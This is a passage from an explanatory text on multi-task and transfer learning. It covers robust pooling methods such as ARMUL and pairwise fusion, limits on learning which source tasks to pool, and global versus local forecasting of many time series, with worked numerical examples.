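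Statisticians call this soft thresholding. By contrast, a squared penalty pulls less and less as a task nears the centre, so it never makes two tasks exactly equal, and it moves distant tasks the most. In ARMUL, as in Efron and Morris's limited-translation estimator, no estimate moves more than a set distance from the task's own average.

Duan and Wang show that the centre is the value of c at which the differences xⱼ − c, each capped at λ in either direction, add up to zero. If every sample mean lies within λ of the grand mean, no difference is capped, so the centre is the grand mean and ARMUL returns the pooled estimate for every task. A task whose sample mean is more than λ from the centre contributes only λ or −λ to the sum, however far away it is. For example, suppose nine tasks have sample means of 0, a tenth has 5, and λ = 0.4. The pooled estimate is 0.5. ARMUL's centre is 0.4/9, or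 about 0.044, which becomes the estimate for the nine tasks, while the tenth gets 4.6. The nine tasks would get the same estimate if the tenth sample mean were 5,000.

### Why λ doesn't depend on how much the tasks differ

The penalty λ has to be large enough to outweigh the noise in the task estimates. Among m sample means, each from n observations with noise variance 1, the largest error is about √(2 ln m/n), which is three standard errors for 100 tasks. A λ above this level merges all the tasks if they are identical, and if they are very different, it moves each estimate by an amount comparable to the largest error among the separate estimates. One value of λ therefore works in both cases, and choosing it requires only the number of tasks, the sample size and the noise variance, which can be estimated from each task's own data.

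Duan and Wang state the error in terms of two unknown quantities. All but a fraction ε of the true averages lie within δ of a common point, and the rest, the outlier tasks, can be anywhere. With high probability, the mean squared error over all tasks is at most of the order of

1/(mn) + min(δ², 1/n) + ε/n,

leaving out logarithms. The first two terms are the minimax rate for federated learning from the last section, with δ in place of R. The third is the cost of the outliers. Each outlier pulls the centre with a force of at most λ, so together they shift it by roughly ελ, and the estimates for the outliers themselves have errors of order 1/n.

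Duan and Wang also prove a lower bound of the same form for methods that know ε and δ in advance, so not knowing them increases the error by at most a factor of order ln m. Without outliers, the better of pooled and local training is already optimal, but with outliers neither is. Suppose five of the 100 devices, each with 500 examples, are outliers and the other 95 are identical. A single distant outlier can ruin the pooled estimate, and local training has an error of 0.002. Ignoring constants and logarithms, ARMUL's error is 0.00002 + 0.0001 = 0.00012.

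The constants are again large. For these 100 devices and 95% confidence, the λ in Duan and Wang's theorem is 23 standard errors, so ARMUL could multiply the expected squared error of a distant task by about 550. Even with λ at three standard errors, a distant task's expected squared error is ten times that of its separate estimate, because ARMUL always leaves the task's estimate λ away from the separate one. Duan and Wang's guarantee for individual tasks compares the largest errors across tasks, and the worst of 100 separate estimates is off by about three standard errors, so by that measure the loss is only about a factor of two. In practice, Duan and Wang choose the constant in λ by cross-validation.

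For the 18 baseball players, √(2 ln 18) is 2.4 standard errors, and even Roberto Clemente's early average was only about two standard errors from the mean. With λ at that level, ARMUL would merge all 18 players, and its total error would equal the pooled estimate's 5.66, slightly above the James–Stein estimator's 5.01. It would also estimate Clemente's average at .265, well below the .346 he went on to bat.

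The learner can't tell from the data how much ARMUL has gained, because an estimate of δ is off by about 1/√n. That error can change the error bound by as much as 1/n, which is the largest value the bound can take. The next section describes a problem in which the data don't even allow the learner to choose well.

### Models with many parameters

The same limit on movement holds for regression and other smooth convex losses. The slope of the penalty never exceeds λ, so at ARMUL's solution the slope of the task's own training loss is at most λ. If that loss has a curvature of at least a near its minimum, its slope reaches λ within a distance λ/a of the minimum, so ARMUL's model for the task lies within λ/a of the separate model, provided that λ is not too large. For d parameters, Duan and Wang recommend a λ proportional to √((d + ln m)/n), and the three terms of the error rate become d/(mn),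 min(δ², d/n) and εd/n.

Duan and Wang also let ARMUL pull each task towards the nearest of K centres, or towards a K-dimensional subspace as with the shared linear features two sections ago, rather than towards a single common model. For K centres, they prove that, with high probability, the method assigns every task to its correct group and returns exactly the pooled fit of each group. The theorem requires centres at least a fixed distance apart, groups of similar sizes, and differences within a group that are small compared with the noise. It is compatible with Zhao and colleagues' proof that a learner can't identify near neighbours, because that proof concerns devices about one standard error apart. The theorem also assumes that the algorithm finds the best assignment. The problem is not convex, so an algorithm that alternates between updating the centres and the assignments can get stuck.

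In simulations with 30 regression tasks, each with 50 coefficients and 200 examples, ARMUL matched pooling when the tasks were similar. Its largest error on any task never exceeded that of separate fits, even when the tasks were far apart. When outliers replaced a fifth of the tasks, ARMUL remained accurate on the other 24, while pooling became much worse.

Duan and Wang's real data came from 30 volunteers who carried a smartphone at the waist. Each volunteer's data formed one task, which was to distinguish sitting from five other activities using logistic regression on 100 combinations of the phone's motion measurements, with 225 to 328 training examples. Separate models misclassified 1.95% of test examples. The table gives the error rates, averaged over 100 random splits, of methods that assume a common structure, either strictly or through ARMUL's penalty.

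| Assumed structure | Strict | With ARMUL |
|---|---|---|
| One common model | 3.48% | 1.12% |
| A few groups of volunteers | 2.15% | 0.84% |
| A low-dimensional subspace | 1.30% | 0.80% |

Pooling does worse than separate training here, so the volunteers clearly differ, but ARMUL with a single centre beats both. The standard deviations are between 0.2 and 0.4 points. The comparison includes no method with a squared penalty, so it is evidence that partial pooling helps, but not that an unsquared penalty works better than a squared one.

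### Directions in which a task has little data

When a task's inputs barely vary in some direction, the loss is almost flat in that direction and a is close to zero. ARMUL's guarantee is then very weak because it contains the factor 1/a. Separate regression doesn't have this problem when the goal is prediction, because a coefficient that the data can't determine hardly affects the predictions on those data. Kim (2026), in *Multi-task Linear Regression without Eigenvalue Lower Bounds*, therefore measures the distance between two models by their predictions. The penalty is λ times the root mean square difference between the predictions of θⱼ and θ₀ on task j's own inputs. Agorio and colleagues' limit on outputs follows a similar idea.

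With squared loss, moving away from the separate fit raises the training loss by exactly half the mean squared change in predictions. Measured by the root-mean-square change in predictions, the curvature is therefore 1 in every direction that changes them, whatever the inputs, and the penalty changes a task's predictions by at most λ. With λ of order √(d/n), this adds an error of order d/n, the same order as the separate fit's error. Kim proves that each task's error on its own inputs is at most of this order, up to logarithmic factors, however different the tasks are.

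Gaining from other tasks takes an assumption, which Kim calls balancedness. In every direction, the mean square of a task's inputs must be at most B times the average over the similar tasks. If the inputs all vary alike, B is 1. If each task's inputs vary in directions that no other task covers, B equals the number of similar tasks, and there is nothing to share. When B is small compared with m and 1/ε, the error of a similar task is, up to constants and logarithms,

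Bd/(mn) + min(Bδ², d/n) + B²ε²d/n.

When the tasks are identical and B = 10, pooling 100 tasks reduces the variance only as much as pooling 10 tasks does when B = 1. The learner does not need B, δ or ε as inputs.

In Kim's simulations with 30 tasks, a tenth of them outliers, the average error of Kim's method was between 0.014 and 0.026 as δ varied, while the errors of pooling, separate training and ARMUL all stayed above 0.041. In a harder setting where half the tasks were outliers, Kim's method was the most accurate at B = 5, but separate training was slightly better for larger B.

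Kim also used the smartphone data, but with standing as the activity to detect and with all 561 measurements. Each volunteer then has fewer training examples than measurements, so the loss is completely flat in some directions. Kim's method misclassified 1.25% of test examples, separate training 4.67%, ARMUL 5.24% and pooling 7.61%. ARMUL's loss to separate training shows that its safety depends on the curvature assumption. (These figures are not comparable with the previous table, where the activity and the inputs were different.)

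The theory doesn't explain the large gain of Kim's method here. Kim estimates B at about 30 and describes this as far from the worst case, but 30 is the number of tasks, which is the largest value the estimate can take. At that value, the bound guarantees no improvement over separate training. B can be this large because of a single direction that only one volunteer's data covers, so the volunteers may still share a lot in all the other directions.

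### Pulling pairs of tasks together

A common centre suits tasks that are similar in every respect, but tasks may share some coefficients and differ in others. In *Multitask Regression with Pairwise Fusion*, Li and Li (2026) drop the centre and penalise the absolute difference between every pair of tasks' coefficients, separately for each predictor. The kink in the absolute value again makes some coefficients exactly equal, but the tasks that share a coefficient can differ from one predictor to the next.

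Their measure of heterogeneity is a count. For each predictor, find the most common coefficient among the tasks and count the tasks that deviate from it. Let u be the total number of such exceptions, and k the number of predictors that matter in at least one task, out of p. With a further penalty that removes irrelevant predictors, the squared error summed over all tasks and coefficients is of the order of

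(σ²/n) · (k ln(ep/k) + u ln(ekm/u)).

The first term is the error from finding and estimating the shared coefficients, and the second is the error from the exceptions. Li and Li prove a lower bound of the same form. They assume normally distributed inputs that vary in every direction. This is a condition on the underlying distribution, and Kim avoids a similar condition on the sample. The λ in this theorem also depends on u, which the learner doesn't know, so in practice they choose λ by cross-validation.

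With 60 tasks, 180 predictors of which 12 matter, and exceptions in a tenth of the 720 relevant coefficients, the formula gives 282σ²/n, compared with 764σ²/n when all coefficients differ, a ratio of 2.7. In a simulation with these numbers, the errors were 8.34 and 29.08, a ratio of 3.5.

A simpler simulation had 60 tasks with 40 relevant predictors and 140 examples each. The table gives the total squared error, with the penalties tuned on a separate data set.

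| Coefficients that are exceptions | Separate (ridge) | Pooled (ridge) | Pairwise fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 46.4 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 10% | 46.4 | 95.0 | 12.3 |
| 40% | 46.3 | 211.4 | 31.9 |
| 100% | 46.5 | 277.3 | 45.5 |

When one coefficient in ten differs across tasks and the rest are the same, pooling has twice the error of separate estimation. Pairwise fusion has about a quarter of the error of separate estimation in that case, and about the same error when the tasks share no coefficients.

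Li and Li then applied the method to electricity use in 18,496 American households, with the 50 states and the District of Columbia as tasks. The estimated coefficient for heating degree days, a measure of cold weather, was equal everywhere except Alaska. The coefficient for electric heating ranged from 0.139 in Florida and Mississippi to 0.547 in Montana, and no more than 11 states shared any one value. They don't compare the method's prediction error with that of separate or pooled models, so the example doesn't show whether it predicts better.

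### When the method pools exactly the right tasks

Li and Li also ask when pairwise fusion gives identical models to tasks that really are identical. Suppose that all but q of the m tasks share their whole coefficient vector, and that the other q differ from it on at most h predictors. They prove that the method merges the identical tasks exactly, with high probability, under three conditions that hold up to constants:

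- m is at least q√h, so the identical tasks greatly outnumber the exceptions.
- n is at least (1 + hq) ln(epm).
- The total number of examples, mn, is at least p(1 + q√h).

When q and h are small, the theorem allows each task to have far fewer examples than predictors, too few to fit the task separately. The error of the shared model is the error of pooling plus a term for the q other tasks. As in ARMUL, the influence of each of these tasks doesn't grow with its distance from the group, so they shift the shared model only slightly. The λ in this theorem doesn't depend on q or h.

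The theorem requires the shared coefficients to be exactly equal, and it doesn't guarantee that the other q tasks stay separate from the group. A task that differs only slightly may therefore be merged with the group, but this adds little error because the difference is small.

Chen and Mukherjee (2026), in *Adaptive Estimation and Inference in Semi-parametric Heterogeneous Clustered Multitask Learning*, recover several groups of tasks without knowing how many groups there are. They first fit every task separately, then refit the tasks together, pulling each pair's estimates strongly toward each other if the first fits were close and hardly at all if they were far apart. If the groups are far enough apart and the first fits are accurate enough, the method finds all the groups with high probability, and its error for each group matches that of pooling the group's data.

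Their setting also covers tasks that have only one quantity in common. For example, a treatment may have the same effect in several hospitals whose patients and records differ in many other ways. The method ties together only the estimated effects. Each hospital models everything else on its own data, and the loss is chosen so that small errors in those models have almost no influence on the estimated effect.

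Li and Li's theorem avoids the restriction of relying on separate first fits. Suppose that 100 tasks with noise variance 1 form ten groups of ten, and that neighbouring groups have true averages 0.2 apart. With 25 observations per task, two sample means from the same group typically differ by 0.28, so the groups can't be identified from the first fits. With 2,500 observations, they typically differ by 0.03, and the groups are clear. Pooling within groups would cut the squared error tenfold in both cases, but a method that relies on separate first fits can find the groups only in the second.

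## A classification problem where the data cannot show which tasks to pool

Duan and Wang's method, ARMUL, comes within a logarithmic factor of methods that are given the similarity of the tasks in advance. *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning* (Hanneke and Kpotufe, 2020) describes a classification problem in which no method can adapt in this way. As with the web users, one task is the target and the other m tasks are sources. The same classifier is best for every task. The tasks differ only in how much their data reveal about it, and a learner who sees only the data can't tell which tasks are informative.

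### Weak data can drown out good data

Suppose inputs come in two kinds, A and B. Every classifier in the class labels A correctly, so the learner only has to decide whether B is positive or negative. In every task, the same label is more common for B, so all tasks have the same best classifier. The target has 100 examples, about half of kind B, and 75% of those have the right label. A source has 80,000 examples, all of kind B, but only 50.03% have the right label.

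ERM on the merged data takes a majority vote on B. Among the source's votes, the right label leads by 50 on average, with a standard deviation of about 283. The target's votes add only 25 to this lead. The pooled classifier therefore mislabels B about 40% of the time, and each time its excess risk is 0.25 on the target but only 0.0006 on the source. The target's own 100 examples would give the wrong label in only about one in 10,000 samples.

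The example follows a construction that Hanneke and Kpotufe use to prove that pooling can work well for one task and badly for another, even though the two have the same best classifier. Pooling does harm here because it gives weak examples as much weight as good ones, and the weak ones add mostly noise. The harm is not bias, since the pooled data favour the right label and about 25 million source examples of the same quality would be enough to identify it.

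### Transfer exponents and label noise

Hanneke and Kpotufe measure how informative a source is by its transfer exponent ρ. A source has exponent ρ if every classifier h in the class satisfies

excess risk of h on the target ≤ C · (excess risk of h on the source)^(1/ρ)

for a constant C. With ρ = 1, a classifier that is nearly the best on the source is also nearly the best on the target. With ρ = 2 and C = 2, a classifier with an excess risk of 0.0001 on the source may have one of 0.02 on the target. An infinite exponent gives no guarantee at all. In terms of learning rates, n source examples are worth about n^(1/ρ) target examples, so at ρ = 2 it takes 10,000 source examples to replace 100 target examples.

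The transfer exponent is a less pessimistic measure than the divergence between domains. In the earlier threshold example, the exponent is 1, with C = 2, so the source data are about as useful as target data. Using the divergence bound would mean discarding this ideal source after a few target examples.

Transfer can also be easier in one direction than in the other. Suppose one task's inputs are spread evenly around the correct threshold, while the density of another's grows in proportion to distance from it. A threshold that is off by 0.1 then mislabels about 10% of inputs in the first task but only about 1% in the second. The exponent is 2 from the second task to the first and 1 in the other direction. The best group of tasks to merge can therefore differ between targets.

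The problem also depends on how noisy the labels are. A number β between 0 and 1 describes this through the Bernstein class condition, which every task must meet:

share of inputs on which h and the best classifier disagree ≤ C′ · (excess risk of h)^β.

At β = 1, a classifier that differs from the best one on many inputs must have a clearly higher error. At β = 0, the condition allows any amount of noise. The best possible excess risk from n examples of a single task is of order n^(−1/(2−β)). For 10,000 examples, this order is 0.0001 at β = 1 and 0.01 at β = 0.

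Hanneke and Xu (2026), in *When More Data Doesn't Help*, apply the condition to inputs like A and B. If B makes up a share p of a task's inputs and C′ = 2, the right label must appear on at least a share ½(1 + 2^(−1/β) · p^(1/β − 1)) of the B examples. At β = 1 this minimum is 75%, however rare B is. At β = ½ it falls as B gets rarer, reaching 50.125% when B makes up 1% of the inputs. So at β = ½, a source with few B examples can also have almost random labels on them.

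### What a ranking of the sources is worth

Sort the tasks by increasing exponent, with the target itself included at ρ = 1. Let Nₖ be the total number of examples in the first k tasks and ρₖ the exponent of the k-th. If all exponents are at least 1, the minimax rate for a learner who knows the exponents is

the minimum over k of Nₖ^(−1/((2−β)ρₖ)),

up to constants and logarithms. Running ERM on the first k tasks, with the best k, attains it.

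For example, suppose β is 0 and there are 10,000 sources with 100 examples each, of which ten have exponent 1 and 9,990 have exponent 3. Merging only the ten gives an error of order 0.03, while merging everything gives 0.1. The best learner leaves out 99.9% of the data, even though all of it comes from tasks that share the target's best classifier. If the 9,990 sources had exponent 1.5 instead, merging everything would give 0.01, so including them would help.

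With m sources there are 2^(m+1) possible groups of tasks, but the learner only has to consider the m + 1 groups that follow the ranking. Hanneke and Kpotufe show that the learner needs only the ranking, not the exponents or β. For each k, their procedure merges the first k tasks and keeps every classifier whose training error on the merged data is not significantly above the lowest. It then returns any classifier that it kept for every k. The best classifier probably passes all these tests, so the procedure usually has something to return. Any classifier it returns has passed the test for the best k, so it has a low error on the target.

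The ranking does not have to be exact. Swapping two sources does no harm if both belong in the best group or both lie outside it. A learner can sometimes get such a ranking from outside the data. For example, when a task changes slowly over time, recent examples are usually more relevant than old ones.

### Why the data can't supply the ranking

To see why the learner can't work out the ranking, suppose that ten good sources contain only B examples, all correctly labeled. Another 10,000 sources also contain only B examples, but their labels are fair coin flips. The learner has no target data and doesn't know which sources are good.

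With one example per source, the good sources contribute ten correct votes and the other sources contribute 10,000 random votes. By chance, the random votes typically favor one label by about 100, far more than ten, so the majority is wrong 46% of the time. A learner who knew the ten good sources would always be right.

With more examples per source, the learner can look for sources whose labels all agree, as they do in every good source. The labels in a coin-flip source sometimes all agree too, and they are then wrong as often as right. The best method is to choose the label that more of these unanimous sources have. The table shows how often this method fails.

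| Examples per source | Coin-flip sources with unanimous labels | Chance of the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 46% |
| 3 | 2,500 | 42% |
| 5 | 625 | 34% |
| 10 | 20 | 1% |

Ten examples per source are enough to identify the good sources among 10,000 coin-flip sources, but not among 1.3 million, where the chance of the wrong answer is again 42%. With 20 examples per source, it takes 1.3 billion coin-flip sources to reach that chance, because each additional example doubles the number needed.

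Hanneke and Kpotufe's proof works in the same way. Their good sources are also perfect, but their noisy sources must satisfy the Bernstein condition, so they favour the right label slightly and produce B only rarely. They prove that without the ranking, no method can guarantee a better rate than that of separate estimation, n₀^(−1/(2−β)), where n₀ is the number of target examples. With the ranking, the error can be made arbitrarily small if there are enough sources. The result holds even if the learner knows exactly how both kinds of source generate their data, except for the right label for B and which sources are good.

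The proof needs n, the number of examples per source, to be below 2/β − 1, because examples of kind B become rarer as the number m of noisy sources grows. For the noisy sources together to leave the label in doubt, each must favour the right label less as m grows, and the Bernstein condition then forces the share of B to fall roughly as m^(−β/(2−β)). A noisy source looks like a good one only if all n of its examples are of kind B, so the number of noisy sources that look good scales as m^(1 − nβ/(2−β)), which grows with m only if n < 2/β − 1. The theorem therefore covers at most two examples per source at β = ½, and at most 18 at β = 0.1.

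The constants in the proof are far from realistic. For 16 good sources, two examples per source and β = 0, the proof requires about 270 billion noisy sources and guarantees failure in only about one in 100,000 samples. The coin-flip example shows that the difficulty arises with far fewer sources.

### More examples per source don't remove the problem

Hanneke and Kpotufe left open whether a learner with many examples per source could compare and rank the sources. Hanneke and Xu prove that in general it can't, for any n and any β strictly between 0 and 1. They make the good sources, which they call fair, noisy too, so perfect labels no longer identify them. Both good and bad sources produce mostly A examples and have nearly random labels on B, but in the fair sources B is more common and its labels are slightly more accurate. The target is another fair task, with no data.

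The construction still needs at least n^(nβ/(1−β)) sources. At β = ½ this is nⁿ, so ten examples per source require 10 billion sources, of which about 4.6 million are fair. Ignoring constants, a learner who knows which sources are fair can guarantee an error of about 0.000008, while no method that uses only the data can guarantee less than 0.0001. With 100 examples per source, the construction needs 10²⁰⁰ sources. The theorem therefore rules out a general guarantee for large n, but no real collection of tasks comes close to this size. Hanneke and Xu doubt that exponentially many tasks would occur in practice.

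### How far pooling gets

Hanneke and Kpotufe also derive a guarantee for plain pooling that holds at any noise level. The merged sample has N examples, so the pooled classifier's excess risk, averaged over all tasks, is of order N^(−1/(2−β)). No task can have a negative excess risk. If k of the m sources are good and all have the same amount of data, the average over the good ones is then at most m/k times the average over all. For good sources with exponent 1, the pooled classifier's error on the target is therefore of order

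(m/k) · N^(−1/(2−β)),

leaving out constants and logarithms. Knowing the good sources would give (kn)^(−1/(2−β)).

The table applies both formulas to 10,000 sources with 100 examples each, at the hardest noise level, β = 0. The merged sample has a million examples, so the second factor is 0.001.

| Good sources | Pooling all sources | Merging only the good ones |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.032 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.010 |
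| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.003 |
| 5,000 | 0.002 | 0.0014 |

With ten good sources, the pooling guarantee is uninformative because it only bounds the excess risk by a value of at least 1, which the excess risk can't exceed anyway. A learner that knows which ten sources are good has an error of order 0.03. Using a single good source would give 0.1, so the pooling guarantee improves on that only when more than 100 sources are good. In general, more than √m sources must be good for the pooling guarantee to improve on using a single good source.

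Pooling can fail even with ten good sources. Suppose these sources have the right label on 60% of their examples and the other sources label at random. The good sources give the right label a lead of 200 votes, but the margin among the random votes has a standard deviation of about 1,000, so the pooled classifier is wrong 42% of the time. Trusting only sources with a clear majority doesn't help much, because about 280 of the random sources favour the right label by 60–40 or more by chance, and about as many favour the wrong one by that margin.

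The same formulas show when pooling is good enough:

- If at least half the sources are good, m/k is at most 2, so pooling loses only a constant factor. The same is true for any fixed share of good sources, though the factor grows as the share shrinks.
- If β = 1, pooling is nearly optimal however few sources are good. In the example with ten good sources, both formulas give 0.001. Weak sources may contain few B examples, but the labels on those are mostly right, so they can't outvote the good sources.
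- If there are few sources, the loss is small in any case. With one good source and β = 0, the pooling guarantee is √m times that of the good source alone, which is about 3 for ten sources and 100 for 10,000.

Pooling is also nearly the best adaptive method in Hanneke and Xu's construction. With the smallest number of sources their theorem allows, the pooling guarantee matches their lower bound for adaptive methods up to a logarithmic factor. The data contain so little information about which sources are fair that a learner gains almost nothing by weighting the sources unequally.

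In some problems, the data can show which tasks to pool. Suppose one source has the right label on 75% of its 1,000 examples, and the labels in 4,000 other sources with 1,000 examples each are coin flips. Pooling all the examples gives the wrong label about 40% of the time. But the right label leads by 500 examples in the good source, while the largest lead in any other source is typically about 120. Hanneke and Xu propose testing each source separately, keeping the classifiers that fit it about as well as the best one does, and returning a classifier that survives every test. In this example, the good source's test rules out the wrong label, and the other tests rule out neither. Hanneke and Xu leave open which adaptive method is best overall, and what happens when the number of tasks is neither very small nor exponential in n.

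### Which assumptions make adaptation possible

ARMUL's guarantee doesn't conflict with these results, because it rests on three assumptions that this problem violates:

- Most tasks are similar. With ten good sources among 10,000, the useful tasks are the exceptions.
- Each task's own fit has noise of a known size, so the learner has to find out only how far apart the tasks are. In the classification problem, the learner doesn't know how informative each source is.
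- Similar tasks have similar parameters, not just the same best classifier. A coin-flip source and a source with 60% right labels can share a best classifier, but the shares of positive labels that ARMUL would estimate for them are different.

If nearly all tasks are outliers, ARMUL's guarantee is no better than that of separate estimation, so ARMUL isn't guaranteed to find a small minority of useful tasks either.

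Knowing the noise level doesn't by itself make it possible to adapt to unknown differences between tasks. Chakraborty and Maity (2026), in *The Statistical Cost of Adaptation in Multi-Source Transfer Learning*, study a learner who estimates d parameters for one target, using an estimate from every task with a known noise level. They compare a learner who knows how far each source is from the target with one who doesn't. With a single source, not knowing the distance increases the error by at most a logarithmic factor, but with two sources the increase can be larger.

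Suppose that d = 1, the noise variance is 1, and two sources with 10,000 observations each have true averages of 0 and 0.05. The target has 100 observations, and its true average equals that of one of the sources. A learner who knows which source matches has an expected squared error of about 0.0001. The target's sample mean has a standard error of 0.1, which is too large to tell 0 from 0.05. A learner who doesn't know which source matches can average the two, with an error of about 0.0007, and no other method does much better in both cases. With a million observations per source, the error falls to 0.000001 for a learner who knows the matching source but stays above 0.0005 for one who doesn't.

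This confusion matters less when there are more parameters. With d = 100 and 10,000 observations per source, the informed learner already has an error of about 0.01, and choosing the wrong source in the example would add only 0.0025. Chakraborty and Maity prove that for a fixed number of sources, at least two, adaptation is possible when n is at most of order d times the number of target examples, and impossible when n is much larger. Adaptation also gets harder with more sources. If the sources and the target have equal sample sizes, it is possible with up to about √d sources and impossible with many more than d.

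These limits apply to a learner trying to match the informed learner for every set of distances, including sets where only one source is near the target. ARMUL avoids them by requiring most tasks to be similar. Chakraborty and Maity show that other restrictions also narrow the gap to the informed learner: a known order of the sources from nearest to farthest, sources that fall into a few clusters, or unhelpful sources so far from the target that a simple test can exclude them.

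## Forecasting many time series with one model

A time series is a sequence of measurements over time, such as the monthly sales of one product. A retailer may need forecasts for thousands of series, and each series is then a task. Forecasters call a method local if it fits a separate model to each series and global if it fits one model to all of them. *Multi-layer Stack Ensembles for Time Series Forecasting* (2025) lists exponential smoothing and ARIMA among the local methods. Exponential smoothing averages past values, giving older ones less weight, and ARIMA forecasts from a weighted sum of recent values and forecast errors. Each has only a few parameters to fit per series.

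A global method is a pooled estimator, so it is likely to be biased when the series behave differently. Montero-Manso and Hyndman (2021) argue in *Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series* that giving the model more past values and a more flexible form can reduce this bias, even if the series have nothing in common.

### One rule for two different series

Suppose series A doubles every month and series B halves. A has gone 1, 2, 4 and will next be 8. B has gone 16, 8, 4 and will next be 2. The local rules multiply A's last value by 2 and B's by ½. A global rule that uses only the last value has the same input, 4, for both series, so it must give them the same forecast. The best compromise, 5, is off by 3 for each.

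With two past values, one rule is exact for both series:

next value = 2.5 · (last value) − (the value before it).

For A this gives 2.5 · 4 − 2 = 8, and for B it gives 2.5 · 4 − 8 = 2. The rule stays exact in every later month. For growth factors a and b, the two weights are a + b and −ab. In a series that grows by the factor a, the second-to-last value is the last value divided by a, so the second term subtracts b times the last value and leaves a times the last value. Each additional growth factor requires one more past value.

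Noise makes the problem harder. Suppose each value of A is 0.8 times the previous value plus noise with variance 1, and each value of B is −0.8 times the previous value plus the same kind of noise. The correct local rules have the lowest possible expected squared error, which is 1. The best global rule with one past value has a weight of zero, because 0.8 and −0.8 average to zero, and its error is 2.78. With two past values, the best linear rule is 0.64 times the value two months back, and its error is 1.64. Adding earlier values to a linear rule doesn't reduce the error further.

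A nonlinear rule can do better. It adds up the products of neighbouring past values, then multiplies the last value by 0.8 if the sum is positive and by −0.8 if it is negative. With about twenty past values, the sum is nearly always positive for A and negative for B, and the error is close to 1. For the same two series, the bias of pooling is therefore 1.78 for rules with one past value, 0.64 for linear rules and almost zero for the nonlinear rule.

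### Why one function is enough

The argument holds for any local method. A local method fits a model to the past of a series and then applies it to that same past. This whole procedure is a single function from past values to a forecast, and the function is the same for every series. A global model can therefore give exactly the same forecasts if the model class is rich enough and the model takes the whole history as input.

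Montero-Manso and Hyndman point out that in regression generally, a single function can't always match the predictions of separate functions, because two tasks can have the same input and different outcomes. For example, sales of ice cream and of umbrellas both depend on temperature, but in different ways, so no single function of temperature can predict both. Including each product's own past sales in the inputs removes this conflict, because even a method that fits each series separately would give two identical series the same forecast.

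A local method is fitted to the whole history of each series, so it may forecast two series differently even if their last 12 values are the same. A global model with a memory of 12 values gives both the same forecast. To match local models, a global model may therefore need a longer memory than any of them.

The result only guarantees that a suitable function exists. A learner still has to find it from limited data, and estimates from a richer function class have more variance.

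### How much complexity a global model can afford

Montero-Manso and Hyndman compare the two approaches with generalisation bounds for finite classes, which rest on the same uniform convergence argument as the bounds for web users. They assume that the loss lies between 0 and 1, that the series are independent, and that each is worth n independent examples, which is fewer than its number of observations. Let the local method choose from |Hⱼ| functions for series j, and the global method from |J| functions. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected loss averaged over the m series is below the average training loss plus

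- √((ln|H₁| + … + ln|Hₘ| + ln(2/δ))/(2mn)) for the local method
- √((ln|J| + ln(2/δ))/(2mn)) for the global method.

The local sum has one term per series because the method makes a separate choice for each. If it picks one of three functions for each of m series, there are 3ᵐ possible combinations. As series are added, the sum grows as fast as the data, so the local bound doesn't improve. In the global bound, ln|J| stays fixed, so the term containing it shrinks towards zero.

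A computer usually stores a parameter in 64 bits, so each parameter adds about 44 to the logarithm of the class size. The two terms are then equal when the global model has as many parameters as all the local models combined. One of the paper's data sets has 617 monthly series, and automatic ARIMA fits about 1,600 parameters to them in total. If each series is worth 100 independent examples, the term at 95% confidence is 0.76 for the ARIMA models and 0.095 for a global linear model with 25 past values.

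A global model with enough parameters to reproduce every local rule gains nothing over separate local models. In the growth-factor example, each local rule has one parameter and a linear global rule for m series needs m, so pooling saves no parameters. The same was true of a shared layer with as many features as tasks. Global models have an advantage only if far fewer parameters capture most of the differences between the series, and whether they do can't be determined from the theory.

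Montero-Manso and Hyndman describe the rule that a better bound means a better method as a heuristic, and it fails in the example of the web users. Series that move together, such as sales of many products in a recession, violate the bounds' independence assumption. The bounds also cover only the average over series. For a single series, the local method has the better bound when both methods use the same class, because it fits that series at least as closely.

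### The experiments of 2021

Montero-Manso and Hyndman tested deliberately simple global models. The simplest was a linear regression on past values, fitted by least squares to all series at once, with no information about seasons. The local benchmarks were mainly automatic ARIMA, exponential smoothing and the theta method, a variant of exponential smoothing with a trend. They measured accuracy by the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which divides a forecast's average error by the average error, on the training data, of repeating the last value or the value one season earlier.

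The 617 monthly series come from the M1 forecasting competition. The global model's error fell by almost 30% when it used 13 past values instead of 12, and so covered more than a year. With about 25 past values, and so about 25 parameters for the whole set, it beat all the local methods. The comparison slightly favors the global model, because the paper reports the test error for every number of past values, whereas a forecaster has to choose one in advance.

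With a long enough memory, the linear model also beat the local benchmarks on nearly all the other data sets, including later competitions, electricity demand, road traffic and hospital data. The exceptions were a banking competition called CIF2016 and FRED-MD, a collection of American macroeconomic indicators, where it beat only two of the three local methods. On two data sets with many zero sales, a longer memory made the forecasts worse, and Montero-Manso and Hyndman have no good explanation for this. On the hospital data, very long memories made the error rise sharply because they made the model class larger, which increased the variance.

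The clearest test of bias used all 100,000 series of the M4 competition, which range from hourly to yearly data. Every global model had 12 past values as input, and the task was to forecast one step ahead.

| Method | MASE |
|---|---|
| Local: automatic ARIMA | 0.7618 |
| Local: exponential smoothing | 0.7644 |
| Local: theta | 0.7745 |
| Global: linear | 0.9279 |
| Global: neural network | 0.8149 |
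| One neural network per sampling frequency | 0.7632 |
| Global: neural network with added features | 0.7596 |

The linear model, with 12 coefficients, had an error 22% above that of ARIMA. A neural network, also shared across all series, removed about two thirds of this gap. Adding the sampling frequency and other features of each series as inputs removed the rest. The final model beat ARIMA by only 0.3%, which is best read as a tie.

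Local methods had lower training loss than global ones in these experiments, but their loss rose more on new data. Variance therefore hurt them more than bias hurt the global models. Global methods trained on the series to be forecast have since done well in competitions too. According to *Forecasting Retail Sales at Every Grain* (2026), the leading entries in M5, a retail sales competition, used decision trees fitted across many series.

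Pooling remains biased if the learner uses a fixed, small model class. Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann (2024), in *Forecasting with panel data*, compared individual and pooled linear regressions with the same predictors. For house prices in 362 American metropolitan areas, pooling lowered the average squared error by 8%, though individual models did better when the predictors were close to their usual values. For 187 categories of consumer prices, the individual models were the worst of all the methods tried in 44% of categories, and the pooled model in 40%. An empirical Bayes method, like the one for the batting averages, beat the individual models in 98% of categories and was never the worst.

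### Models pretrained on other series

A global model can also forecast series that were not in its training set. Developers now pretrain large neural networks on huge collections of series and apply them to new ones without further fitting, which is called zero-shot forecasting. Such a model can adapt to a series only through the past values it gets as input, much like the nonlinear rule that computed a coefficient from the history.

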